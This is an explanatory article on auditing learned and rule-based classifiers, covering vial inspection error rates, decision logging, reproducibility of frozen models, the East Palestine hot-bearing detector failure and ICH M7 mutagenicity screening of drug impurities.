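# Auditing Learned Classifiers in Quality Inspection and Safety Approval

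## Inspection classifiers, their errors and what an audit needs

Quality inspection checks products, parts or materials against a stated requirement before anyone ships, installs or uses them. Factories have long automated part of this work with cameras, X-ray machines and ultrasonic probes, and software that converts their readings into "accept" or "reject". Safety approval is a related task in which a reviewer decides whether a substance or design, rather than a single item, is safe enough to allow. In both fields, people used to write the software's conditions by hand, but many systems now use a learned classifier, a program that sorts items into classes using parameters fitted to example data. These classifiers help decide whether a vial of medicine leaves the factory, a reactor weld counts as sound, a drug impurity is harmless or a renter pays for a scratch on a car.

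In an audit, someone with no stake in the result checks how the system made its decisions and how often they are wrong. If the system uses hand-written conditions, the auditor can start by reading them. A learned classifier usually has no such conditions to read, so the audit has to rely on records and tests, which somebody has to plan before anything goes wrong.

### One vial, two programs

A rule-based system decides by explicit conditions that people wrote. For example, a system inspecting glass vials of injectable medicine might reject any vial in which a dark region wider than 0.1 millimetres changes place between two photographs, because movement distinguishes a floating particle from a mark on the glass. If the software measures a region at 0.14 millimetres and finds that it moved, it rejects the vial. Those two measurements and the rule fully explain the decision. An engineer who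 thinks the 0.1 limit is too strict can dispute it, and a reviewer can work out on paper that a limit of 0.15 would have let the vial through.

A learned classifier is trained on examples instead of being given a limit written by an engineer. Engineers collect thousands of photographs, people label each one "sound" or "defective", and a training procedure gradually adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new photograph, the program uses multiplication and addition to turn the pixel values into a single number, say 0.83, and the system rejects the vial because 0.83 is high. An auditor can see every step of that calculation, but no parameter stands for "speck" or "0.1 millimetres". Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared four classifiers for silicon wafers, the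 discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. The smallest has 5.4 million parameters and the largest 27.5 million. An auditor who printed them all would have a complete description of the mechanism but still couldn't explain why a classifier made a particular decision.

Some learned classifiers, such as a decision tree with three branches, are small enough to read, but the neural networks that do most image inspection are not. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), software can log the path through a set of rules but not through a neural network, because the network holds no separate list of the alternatives evaluated or the rules applied. The log can then record only the input, the output and the authority under which the system ran.

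A readable rule can of course be a bad rule. Readability only gives people a place to start the argument.

### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

The 0.83 is the vial's score. The threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into an outcome. At a threshold of 0.50, the system rejects every vial that scores 0.50 or more. The trained model produces the scores, but a person normally picks the threshold, and that choice matters as much as the model.

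The trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms is older than machine learning. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), a NASA manual on finding cracks in spaceflight hardware, treats an ultrasonic signal in the same way, counting it as an indication of a flaw if it is above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more flaws but also flags more sound metal. An inspector who reports a flaw everywhere achieves 100% detection but flags all the sound metal too. The manual also distinguishes a flaw, which is an imperfection that a test may detect, from a defect, which is a flaw that fails the acceptance criteria. A system can therefore detect a real scratch and still be wrong to reject the part.

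A missed defect is a defective item that the system passes. A false call is a sound item that it flags; ASTM's *E2862-23*, a standard for analysing inspection trials, uses the same term. Both definitions presuppose the ground truth, meaning the item's real condition as someone established it independently of the classifier. Three rates follow:

- Sensitivity is the share of defective items that the system flags. Engineers who test metal parts call it the probability of detection.
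- Specificity is the share of sound items that the system passes.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are defective.

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 vials, of which 100 are defective, and its system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

| | System rejects | System passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective vials | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound vials | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
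| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The system catches 95 defective vials, misses 5 and wrongly rejects 999 sound ones. Its precision is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%, so the reject bin holds more than ten sound vials for every defective one. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is about 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.9% a system would score by passing every vial.

The unplugged camera therefore has higher accuracy than the real system, even though it catches no defects and the real system cuts the defect rate among released vials from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,800. This happens because sound vials so outnumber defective ones that the real system's 999 false calls outweigh its 95 catches. Jia and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem because about 85% of their labelled wafers show no defect pattern. They reported balanced accuracy instead, which averages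 the success rate over the classes. On that measure, the vial system scores 97% and the unplugged camera 50%.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common defects are. If the same system is run on a test set that is half defective, its precision rises from 8.7% to 99.0%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. A supplier could quote the higher figure in good faith, but the factory could learn almost nothing from it about what share of the items in its own reject bin are defective.

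### Four questions about one decision

Rates describe a system's behavior across many items, but a complaint usually concerns one. An auditor can ask four questions about the decision on that item. Can anyone trace it to the input, model version and settings that produced it? Does running the system again give the same result? Can anyone explain the decision by naming the features of the input that led to it? Was it correct? A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others, though people often assume it does. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) distinguishes explainability, which concerns whether people can interpret a model's decisions, from traceability, which concerns whether they can reconstruct how the system used its data.

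Suppose a hospital finds a glass splinter in a vial that the system passed. The factory kept the photograph, the model version and the threshold, so engineers can easily trace the decision. When they run the photograph again, they get the same low score, 0.12, and the same wrong "pass", however often they repeat it.

Suppose the system rejects a vial and a laboratory then finds a crack at the neck. The decision was correct, but the log contains only a date and the word "reject", and the engineers updated the model that same week, so nobody can establish which version made it. The classifier may even have responded to a reflection at the base of the vial and been right by luck. If so, the true explanation of this correct decision would be a reason to take the system off the line.

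An explanation can also be true when the decision is wrong. For example, a classifier may reject a sound vial because of a harmless air bubble, and engineers may correctly show that the bubble raised the score. Other explanations are convincing but untrue. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output, may look right but miss the parts that did.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the model was fit for the purpose or had the right data. If a factory trains a classifier on clear glass and then runs it on amber glass, every replay will match the original decision without revealing that the classifier was trained on a different kind of glass.

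### Why a frozen model can give a different answer

A frozen model's parameters no longer change, so the version in use is the version that people tested. The same photograph may still get different scores at different times, because the score depends on more than the parameters.

Some of the differences arise before the model starts, when software decodes the camera's compressed file into pixels and resizes the picture. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that common image libraries produce different pixels from the same file, partly because some use a faster, approximate decoding method. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy when the decoder differed from the one used in training, and up to 1.7 points when the resizing method did. It lost 3.95 points with every mismatch in the benchmark combined, including several inside the model's own calculation. *Characterizing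 and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) tested one classifier on five phones, using the same stored photographs. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave matching results, which differed from those of the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The suspected cause was how the operating systems decoded the images, rather than the chips.

Arithmetic is the other source. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100; adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and graphics processors split these sums into pieces and combine them in an order that can vary. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names two further causes: software that tries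 several algorithms and keeps the fastest, and "atomic" operations, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Chips can also differ by design, so *Hawkeye* (2026) lists hardware as a separate cause from the order of operations.

Converting a model to run under other software has hardly ever changed its decisions in tests so far when the conversion kept full 32-bit numbers. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five trained models, four for images and one for text. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision, on 7,854 images for the image models. One conversion tool uses a shorter number format unless the user turns it off, and that default changed 9 decisions of one image model.

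Engineers compress models to 8-bit numbers to make them smaller and often faster, but this can change the models' decisions. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of all decisions while accuracy moved by only 0.15 points. It corrected 102 errors, introduced 114 new ones, and otherwise swapped one wrong answer for another. A team that compared only accuracy before and after would have missed these changes. Decisions can also depend on the processor. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit file on pairs of different processors. Pairs that used the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000 images, while the other pairs agreed on 958 to 965.

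These experiments used general image collections, and Rane's models chose among a thousand classes, so the percentages may not hold for an accept-or-reject decision. In the 8-bit versions that kept their accuracy, Rane found the changed decisions among the images that the original model had barely decided, and this pattern probably carries over. On an inspection line, those would be the vials close to the threshold, which are also the ones people are likely to dispute. Rane's remedy is to keep the 200 inputs with the narrowest margins and run them again after every conversion, which takes little compute. This test exposed all 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions and raised no alarm on the exact conversions.

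### A minimal decision record

A decision record is what the operator stores about one decision. Solozobov proposes a general format with ten compulsory fields: the format's version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether a human overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a tamper check and the level of detail. For inspection that is too little. The model's identity becomes compulsory only at the fuller levels of detail, so the bare minimum proves that a decision took place and does not allow anyone to repeat it. A shorter list in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) comes closer, with the input's identifier, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final label. It includes the threshold because a reviewer has to reconstruct the policy in force as well as the score. Adding what the failed re-runs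 call for gives roughly this:

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Item and decision identifiers | Batch 417, vial 20,316 | Ties the record to a physical object |
| Time and station | 14:02:11, line 3, camera 2 | Places the decision before or after a repair or update |
| Input | Original image file and its hash | Makes a re-run possible |
| Preprocessing version | Decoder, resizing method, crop | Rules changed pixels in or out |
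| Model version | Hash of the parameter file | Identifies the frozen model |
| Software and hardware | Runtime, number format, chip | Rules changed arithmetic in or out |
| Score | 0.83 | Shows how close the case was |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Turns the score into the outcome |
| Outcome | Reject | States what the system did |
| Human action | Inspector 12 accepted the vial at 14:09: "air bubble" | Separates the system's error from the person's |

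A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. Solozobov's format allows a hash in place of the input, which helps to protect personal data. A hash would be a poor substitute for a photograph of a vial, because it can confirm that a surviving file is the original but cannot recover a deleted one.

If a re-run gives a different result, these fields make it possible to find out why. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading software built on language models, describes an auditor who replays a decision, gets another answer, and cannot tell whether the model version, the input or deliberate randomness caused the difference. Ordinary inspection classifiers have no deliberate randomness, but a change in the model version or the input could still explain a different result.

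Storage is a constraint on a fast line, and Solozobov suggests keeping full records of risky decisions and light records of the rest. Applying this to inspection requires care because the five missed vials in the example are among the 98,906 that the system passed. A factory that keeps images only of its rejects therefore discards the evidence of its worst errors.

An audit trail must record both individual decisions and changes to the system in a protected, time-stamped history. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With CGMP* (2016), draft guidance from the US medicines regulator on manufacturing records, describes it as a chronology of the "who, what, when, and why" of a record. If a supervisor raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 on a Tuesday, the decision records from Wednesday contain 0.60, but only the audit trail contains the supervisor's name and reason. Law and regulation add further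 requirements, including European logging duties and PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* on AI in medicine manufacture.

A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it undetected. One common protection is to store in each record the hash of the previous one, so that altering Monday's entry breaks the link to Tuesday's. An operator who controls the whole chain could still recompute it, so Chen and colleagues store a summary hash on a public ledger outside the operator's control. These protections don't ensure that the original entry was true. The original also shouldn't be edited when the ground truth arrives months later, for example from a hospital. Solozobov's format puts such late facts in a new entry that refers to the sealed one.

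### How much a clean test proves

Finding out how often the system is wrong requires testing it on items whose condition is already known, because records are not enough to establish this. A good system may make no mistakes in such a test, and the auditor then has to judge how much that result shows about its error rate.

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials in a row show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean run would be a surprise. Take as the limit the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

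(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a run of *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to say that the rate is below 3/*n* "with 95% confidence". No decision changed on Rane's 7,854 images, so the rate of change is below 0.04% with the same confidence, but not necessarily zero.

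Aerospace inspection uses the same reasoning for detection. *Data Points*, a column on statistics in testing from the standards body ASTM, describes the usual requirement that an inspector show a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, for cracks of a given size. An inspector whose true rate was exactly 90% would find all of 28 cracks with probability 0.9²⁸, about 5.2%, and all of 29 with probability 4.7%, so 29 is the smallest number that brings the chance under 5%. An inspector who misses one of the 29 may get 17 more cracks, and finding 45 out of 46 also supports the claim by the standard calculation. But that calculation assumes the number of cracks was fixed at 46 in advance. With the second chance included, an inspector whose true rate is exactly 90% passes about 7% of the time.

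Higher sensitivity targets require more defective vials for testing. To support a sensitivity of 95%, the vial system would have to catch 59 defective vials without a miss, and to support 99% it would have to catch 299. At one defect per thousand, the factory would have to make about 299,000 vials to get 299 naturally defective ones. Crack inspectors face the same shortage, so they create flaws artificially, for example by cutting fine notches into metal specimens.

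The test should also include sound items, because a machine that rejects everything would detect all 29 of 29 flawed items. NASA's standard therefore requires an estimate of the false-call rate, although Koshti and colleagues note that it sets no maximum. Their examples use a false-call rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this would require testing 299 sound items without a false call.

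The bound depends on the trials being independent. ASTM's column requires the 29 cracks to be of the same type and size, because the detection rate differs between types. Inspecting one crack many times yields information about that crack only, according to AFGROW, a site on crack growth in aircraft structures. Repetition is even less informative with a frozen classifier, where 29 runs on one photograph amount to a single trial. Items from one production lot also resemble each other, so Jia and colleagues kept all the wafers of a lot together, in either the training data or the test data, to avoid overstating performance. The bound applies only to items like those in the test. If the supplier changes the glass or a technician replaces a lamp, the incoming images may shift, which engineers call drift, and the old result becomes a poor guide to the new vials.

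## A rule-based safety check: the hot-bearing detectors at East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after one of its wheel bearings overheated and failed. Trackside detectors had measured that bearing eleven times since 2:45 that afternoon. They compared each measurement with conditions written by people, so investigators could work out why ten of the readings produced no warning to the crew. Few automatic safety checks are easier to audit, but this one still allowed a train with a burning bearing to continue.

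Thirty-eight cars derailed, including eleven tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Three tank cars broke open, a fire started, and about 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. Three days later, contractors deliberately breached five tank cars of vinyl chloride and burned the contents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, called that burn unnecessary in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024).

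### How a detector decides

A bearing sits at each end of a railcar's axle and lets it turn freely. If the bearing's inner parts start to rub, friction heats them and the heat breaks down the lubricant, which makes the friction worse. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle fails, and the frame that carries the wheels loses its support.

A hot-bearing detector uses infrared sensors beside the track to measure the bearings on both sides of a passing train. Software then subtracts the air temperature. A sound bearing typically runs 20 to 25°F above the air, according to the accident report that FRA, the Federal Railroad Administration, issued in July 2024. FRA is the US rail safety regulator, and its report also sets out the conditions that Norfolk Southern used at the time:

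| Alert | Condition | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | More than 200°F above the air | Crew by radio, and the desk | Immediate warning to the crew |
| Warm | More than 170°F and up to 200°F above the air | Desk only | Analyst decides |
| Differential | 115°F hotter than the other bearing on the axle | Desk only | Analyst decides |
| "853", condemnable bearing | Hot trend over several detectors | Desk only | Inspection; analyst talks to the crew and emails the operations centre |
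| "953", temperature spike | A single reading that shows a bearing starting to run hot | Desk only | Analyst monitors, talks to the crew and emails the operations centre; no inspection |

One analyst staffed the desk, working from home on a 12-hour shift and watching alerts from the railroad's entire network. The procedures set no deadline for responding to an 853 or 953 alert. If the analyst did not respond, no process passed the alert to anyone else.

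### The readings on 3 February

The bearing that failed was on the left side of the 23rd car. FRA's report lists the bearing's readings at the last eleven detectors, and subtracting consecutive readings gives the changes between detectors.

| Time (p.m.) | Detector | °F above the air | Change | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45 | LaCarne | 44 | | None |
| 3:19 | Sandusky | 41 | −3 | None |
| 3:44 | Vermilion | 40 | −1 | None |
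| 4:16 | Olmsted Falls | 43 | +3 | None |
| 5:14 | Cleveland, first | 25 | −18 | None |
| 5:54 | Cleveland, second | 21 | −4 | None |
| 6:38 | Twinsburg | 27 | +6 | None |
| 7:13 | Rootstown | 43 | +16 | None |
| 7:47 | Sebring | 38 | −5 | None |
| 8:13 | Salem | 103 | +65 | 953, to the desk |
| 8:52 | East Palestine | 253 | +150 | Absolute, to the crew and the desk |

At 103°F above the air temperature, the Salem reading was well short of the 170°F limit. It could not have met the 115°F differential limit either, because the bearing's partner would have had to be colder than the air. The reading did count as a spike, and the system sent a 953 to the desk. FRA describes the spike condition but gives no figure for how large a jump it requires.

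The analyst did not notice the message, and nobody called the crew. Three other trains had absolute alerts at about 8:13, and the analyst told FRA that those alerts had taken up their attention. Even if the analyst had seen the 953, the procedures would not have required anyone to stop the train.

The train ran for another 41 minutes. At 8:46 a security camera in New Waterford filmed the bearing glowing. The hot car passed the East Palestine detector at 8:52:45, and the radio warning reached the crew 34 seconds later. By then the engineer was slowing for a red signal. The bearing failed completely within about a minute of the warning, and the derailment set off the emergency brakes.

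### Replaying the night with other limits

With written conditions and a log of readings, anyone can change a limit and see what would have happened. No model file or special software is needed. For this bearing the results are as follows:

| Condition | First met at |
|---|---|
| More than 200°F above the air | East Palestine |
| More than 170°F above the air | East Palestine |
| 95°F hotter than the other bearing, if that one was at a normal 20 to 25°F | East Palestine |
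| More than 100°F above the air | Salem |
| More than 40°F above the air | LaCarne, six hours before the derailment |
| A rise of more than 50°F since the last detector | Salem |

Any fixed limit from 44°F to 102°F would have flagged the Salem reading but none of the nine before it. A limit of anywhere from 16°F to 64°F on the rise between detectors would have done the same. Both ranges look wide, but they come from fitting a rule to one bearing whose outcome is already known.

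The railroad also had a rule that worked, the spike condition, which flagged the right bearing at the right detector 41 minutes before the derailment. Norfolk Southern could have kept every threshold the same and changed only the response, so that a 953 went straight to the crew with an order to stop and look. FRA judged that the crew "may have identified" the failing bearing if the procedures had required an inspection. That seems cautious, given that a camera near the Salem detector filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing.

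A deadline for calling the crew might also have been enough, provided the call included an order to stop. The train averaged about 30 mph between Salem and East Palestine, so a call within 15 minutes would have reached the crew with more than ten miles to go.

The 853 condition could hardly have helped, because it required several hot readings. The bearing went from an ordinary 38°F to complete failure in about 30 miles, and the railroad had only one detector, at Salem, between Sebring and East Palestine, so a second hot reading could come only at East Palestine. The 19-mile gap from Salem to East Palestine was not unusual for this route. By FRA's mileposts, the gaps from LaCarne to Sandusky, Vermilion to Olmsted Falls, and Twinsburg to Rootstown were each 20 to 22 miles.

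If the reading had risen steadily, another detector halfway along those 19 miles would have measured about 178°F, but this is a guess. Under Norfolk Southern's limits, that reading would have sent one more message to the same desk. It might also have completed the trend needed for an 853.

None of this shows how many more false calls a stricter limit would cause, because the table covers only one bearing, which was defective. Counting false calls would require readings from all the other bearings and some independent knowledge of their condition.

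A freight car normally has four axles and eight bearings, so this train's 149 cars had about 1,200 bearings. FRA counts 39 detectors between the train's origin and the derailment. If all the cars made the whole trip, the detectors took roughly 46,000 bearing readings from this train. A limit that wrongly flagged one reading in 10,000 would have stopped the train four or five times, and each time somebody would have had to walk along the 1.8-mile train to find the bearing.

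A railroad could measure the real rate by running the proposed limit over a year of stored readings and counting the extra alarms. It would then have to take apart a sample of the flagged bearings to estimate how many were sound, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many defects the new limit still missed.

Lowering the limit could also have made things worse if the extra alerts had gone to the same analyst, who overlooked the 953 while dealing with three absolute alerts. The limit, the route of the messages and the number of people reading them have to be changed together.

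### An accurate log of a misleading temperature

At Salem, the detector logged a bearing at 103°F above air temperature, about halfway to the absolute limit, at the same moment that a camera showed the bearing on fire. Elverd (2024), in *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary*, reported from the NTSB's public meeting that detection at Salem had missed the failed bearing when the train was already on fire. According to PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* (2024), the NTSB found that the trackside equipment had failed to measure the burning bearing's temperature accurately.

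FRA, Norfolk Southern and the manufacturer watched calibration tests at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine, and the detectors passed. Maintenance records also showed calibrations at the required intervals. But an infrared sensor beside the track measures heat from the outside of a bearing, while the damage happens inside. FRA's report describes the difference between the sensor's reading and the air temperature as "a measure of the bearing's internal heat", but on this evidence it can be a poor measure. NTSB cites the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside the bearing as one reason the crew had no adequate warning.

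This decision does well on three of the four questions an auditor can ask about it. The reading can be traced to a detector, a minute and an axle. Anyone who applies the limits to 103°F again will get the same alert, and the rule's conditions fully explain it. Letting the train run on was still wrong, because the reading used in the rule did not represent the state of the bearing. An auditor with only the detector log would have found a warm bearing, a correctly classified alert and an analyst who missed a low-priority message.

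The evidence against the reading came, by luck, from security cameras that Norfolk Southern did not own and whose footage it had no access to before the derailment. Two days after the accident, Norfolk Southern removed the event recorder from the locomotives and gave NTSB its data and video. Ten days later NTSB asked for more video, covering the train's passage over the last four detectors, but the locomotives were back in service by then and had recorded over it. This broke no FRA regulation, but in July 2023 FRA wrote to the largest railroads that it expected them to keep all such recordings until federal investigators had reviewed them.

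According to the report text that NTSB (2024) sent with its recommendations, the surviving sound and pictures from the cab confirm that the crew were alert and responded properly to the alarm. Norfolk Southern had installed the recorders voluntarily, since FRA does not require them on freight locomotives. NTSB first asked FRA to require them in 2010. It renewed the request after East Palestine and was still waiting for the Department of Transportation to respond in February 2025.

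### Who was at fault

Norfolk Southern first responded that the detectors had worked as intended and the crew had followed company rules, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB report* (February 2023). Both statements are accurate, which shifts the question to the people who decided what the detectors should do and what rules the crew should follow.

NTSB and FRA agree that the failed bearing caused the derailment, but they differ on why nobody stopped the train. NTSB says that the sensor's limits, Norfolk Southern's operating procedures and the distance between detectors each helped to deprive the crew of a timely warning. FRA concludes that the detectors "did not contribute to the accident", but that the procedures and the policy of having one analyst at the desk per shift may have contributed.

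FRA and NTSB disagree about the sensor partly because they judged it by different standards. FRA tested whether the detectors met their specification, while NTSB asked whether a detector that met it could detect a failing bearing in time. NTSB's question is the better test of a safety check. A classifier can likewise perform exactly as its supplier promised and still miss a defect that isn't visible in the photographs.

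FRA has the stronger evidence on staffing, because the analyst's own account explains why the message went unread. But a second analyst would have followed the same procedures, which allowed a train with a 953 to keep going. Better staffing would have made a phone call more likely, but it would not have guaranteed that the train stopped.

FRA notes in a footnote to its report that it does not regulate wayside detectors. Federal rules therefore did not set the detectors' limits, their spacing or what a railroad had to do after an alert. FRA does not list this gap among the possible contributing factors. NTSB put the failure of wayside monitoring first among the safety issues in its recommendations, which went to FRA, Norfolk Southern, the railroads' trade association and others.

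Federal law bars the use of FRA's report, including its reconstruction of the desk's failure, in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Residents have a $600 million class action settlement with Norfolk Southern, but Hurt (2026), in *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain*, describes delays and reports of lower payouts than people expected. The company says it has spent more than $2 billion on compensation and litigation.

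### What changed by 2026

The clearest changes came from the industry, whose trade association, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), lists them in *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* (2026). Since July 2025, a railroad has had to take a car out of service when a detector reads 170°F, down from 200°F, and the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others. The AAR says the new limit catches overheating earlier while avoiding excessive false positives, since bearings in good condition can get very hot on the outside in sunny weather. It publishes no count of false alarms at either limit.

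The new limit would not have stopped this train at Salem, where the reading was 67°F below it. Even if the 170°F limit is an actual temperature rather than an excess over the air temperature, the bearing would have reached it only if the air had been at least 67°F, which is implausible for a February night in Ohio. An older part of the same rule, which condemns a bearing 95°F hotter than its partner, probably would not have stopped the train there either. Of the changes on AAR's list, the hundreds of additional detectors and a new trend rule are more relevant to what happened between Salem and East Palestine.

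Government has moved more slowly. In August 2023 FRA published an assessment of Norfolk Southern, in which it raised several concerns about the railroad's use of the detectors and recommended more resilient procedures. FRA (2024) describes that assessment and a working group on wayside detectors within the agency's advisory committee. Minnesota's legislature ordered its own review, the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2025). According to a journalism centre's count, reported in January 2026 in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), FRA had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

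In May 2026, a House committee added the Railway Safety Act, which had stalled for years, to a large transport bill. The amendment, Nehls's *Railway Safety Act of 2026*, has a section on defect detection systems. Hurt reports that AAR objected to mandates in the package "with no proven safety benefit". The bill still needed approval from another House committee, the full House and the Senate. In October, The Intelligencer's *Rail Safety Reform Must Happen Before It's Too Late* (2026), an editorial in a West Virginia newspaper, complained that politicians had "sat on their hands" since the derailment. It welcomed a much narrower bill, to raise federal rail inspectors' pay, as a starting point.

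The new trend rule is the nearest thing to a successor to the 853 and the 953. Each of the six largest railroads used to have its own algorithm for spotting a bearing that was getting hotter. Railinc, a rail data company, reviewed these algorithms with the railroads, and all six now run a common one alongside their own and share its alerts. AAR does not say whether people wrote the common algorithm's conditions or fitted them to past readings, and it gives no limits. An outsider therefore can't run the readings from 3 February through it to see whether it would have stopped the train. That test would require only the published rule if people wrote it, but if it is a learned model, the tester would need the model itself, in the version that was running.

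AAR describes artificial intelligence in another part of the inspection system. Railroads are installing portals that take thousands of images of each car, from all sides, as the train passes at speed. Algorithms pick out possible defects and send them to experts for rapid review, so a person still has to notice the message and act on it.

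## Rules and learned models side by side: screening drug impurities for mutagenicity

Drug companies have to disclose more about the programs that screen impurities than the railroads have disclosed about their new bearing algorithm. Regulators expect a company to use one rule-based program and one learned program, and to submit the results of both.

A medicine made by chemical synthesis contains traces of other substances, such as leftover raw materials and breakdown products. Some may be mutagenic, meaning they can damage DNA and cause mutations, possibly leading to cancer. In the standard laboratory check, the Ames test, a technician exposes bacteria to the substance. The bacteria have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need, and the technician counts the colonies that regain it through mutation. A formal test costs more than $10,000 per compound, according to *AmesNet*, a paper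 on a deep-learning model that predicts the result. Companies also often cannot isolate or make enough of an impurity to test it, as Honma (2025) explains in *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*.

### When two predictions can replace a test

The current rules are in ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), or M7(R2) for short. ICH is the international council in which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines. M7 sorts impurities into five classes:

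| Class | Evidence | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known to be mutagenic and to cause cancer | Keeps it under a limit specific to the compound |
| 2 | Known to be mutagenic, no cancer data | Keeps it under the general limit |
| 3 | Structural alert unrelated to the drug's own structure, no test data | Keeps it under the general limit or runs an Ames test |
| 4 | Same alert as the drug or a related compound, which tested negative | Treats it as non-mutagenic |
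| 5 | No alert, or enough data to dismiss one | Treats it as non-mutagenic |

A structural alert is a part of a molecule that chemists associate with mutations. The general limit for a mutagenic impurity in long-term treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime. For a drug taken at 500 milligrams a day, the limit is three parts per million.

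The company first searches for existing test data. If there are none, it runs two programs that predict the outcome of an Ames test from the chemical's structure. Toxicologists call such programs (Q)SAR models, for "(quantitative) structure-activity relationship". One must apply rules written by experts and the other must be statistical. If neither finds an alert, ICH considers this "sufficient to conclude that the impurity is of no mutagenic concern", and the impurity goes into Class 5 without a laboratory test. An expert can review the predictions "if warranted", so an impurity with no alerts may be accepted without anyone examining its chemistry.

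FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a set of questions and answers on the guideline, adds that a person who looks at the structure and sees no alert cannot replace the software. It also confirms that an impurity with two negative predictions needs no further mutagenicity assessment at up to 1 milligram a day, about 670 times the general limit for a mutagen. If both programs miss a mutagen, only the ordinary purity limits restrict the patient's exposure to it.

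The next revision, M7(R3), will cover N-nitrosamines, a group of unusually potent carcinogens, according to RAPS's *ICH releases guidelines on developing medicines*. A work plan from October 2024, copied in the forum post *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities*, schedules the revision's adoption for May 2028. The planned addendum is about how much nitrosamine a patient may take in, so the two-prediction rule will probably remain.

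### One impurity, two predictions

Suppose a drug contains traces of a raw material that nobody has tested. Its molecule is a benzene ring with an amino group on one side and, directly opposite, a group that pulls electrons strongly away from the ring.

The rule-based program recognises an aromatic amine, a well-known alert, and explains that liver enzymes can turn such amines into reactive forms that bind to DNA. Lhasa Limited makes one such rule-based program, Derek Nexus. According to its web page *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, Derek also attaches a level of confidence, such as "plausible" or "equivocal", and comments on features that weaken an alert, such as electron-withdrawing groups on an aromatic amine. In this case, suppose the program returns "plausible", which counts as positive.

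The learned program was trained on thousands of chemicals with known Ames results. It gives the impurity a 0.35 probability of a positive Ames result, below its threshold of 0.50, so it predicts a negative. It also shows that the amino group raised the probability and the electron-withdrawing group lowered it. Finally, it lists the five most similar training compounds, of which four tested negative and one tested positive.

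A chemist can dispute the rule by asking whether liver enzymes would convert this amine. The learned program's list of fragments is harder to dispute because it contains no chemical reason. The electron-withdrawing group may have a low weight because it blocks the harmful reaction, or because it appeared mostly in training compounds that were harmless for an unrelated reason, such as being too large to enter a bacterium. A chemist can look up the similar compounds to help determine which explanation is right.

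### Resolving a disagreement

If one prediction is positive and the other negative, the company can accept the alert and keep the impurity under 1.5 micrograms a day. It can also pay for an Ames test, and a properly conducted negative result would overrule the alert. Or it can have an expert argue that the positive prediction is wrong.

*An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* points out that M7 prescribes no method for that argument. For this impurity, the expert might notice that the one positive training compound also carries a nitro group, which is a separate alert and could explain its result. The compounds used to derive the aromatic amine rule may all lack an electron-withdrawing group, in which case the rule is based on no examples of this chemical environment. Together with the four negative neighbours, these points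 make a reasonable case for Class 5. That classification will still attract attention, because FDA uses an aromatic amine with a negative prediction as its example of a result that deserves reassessment.

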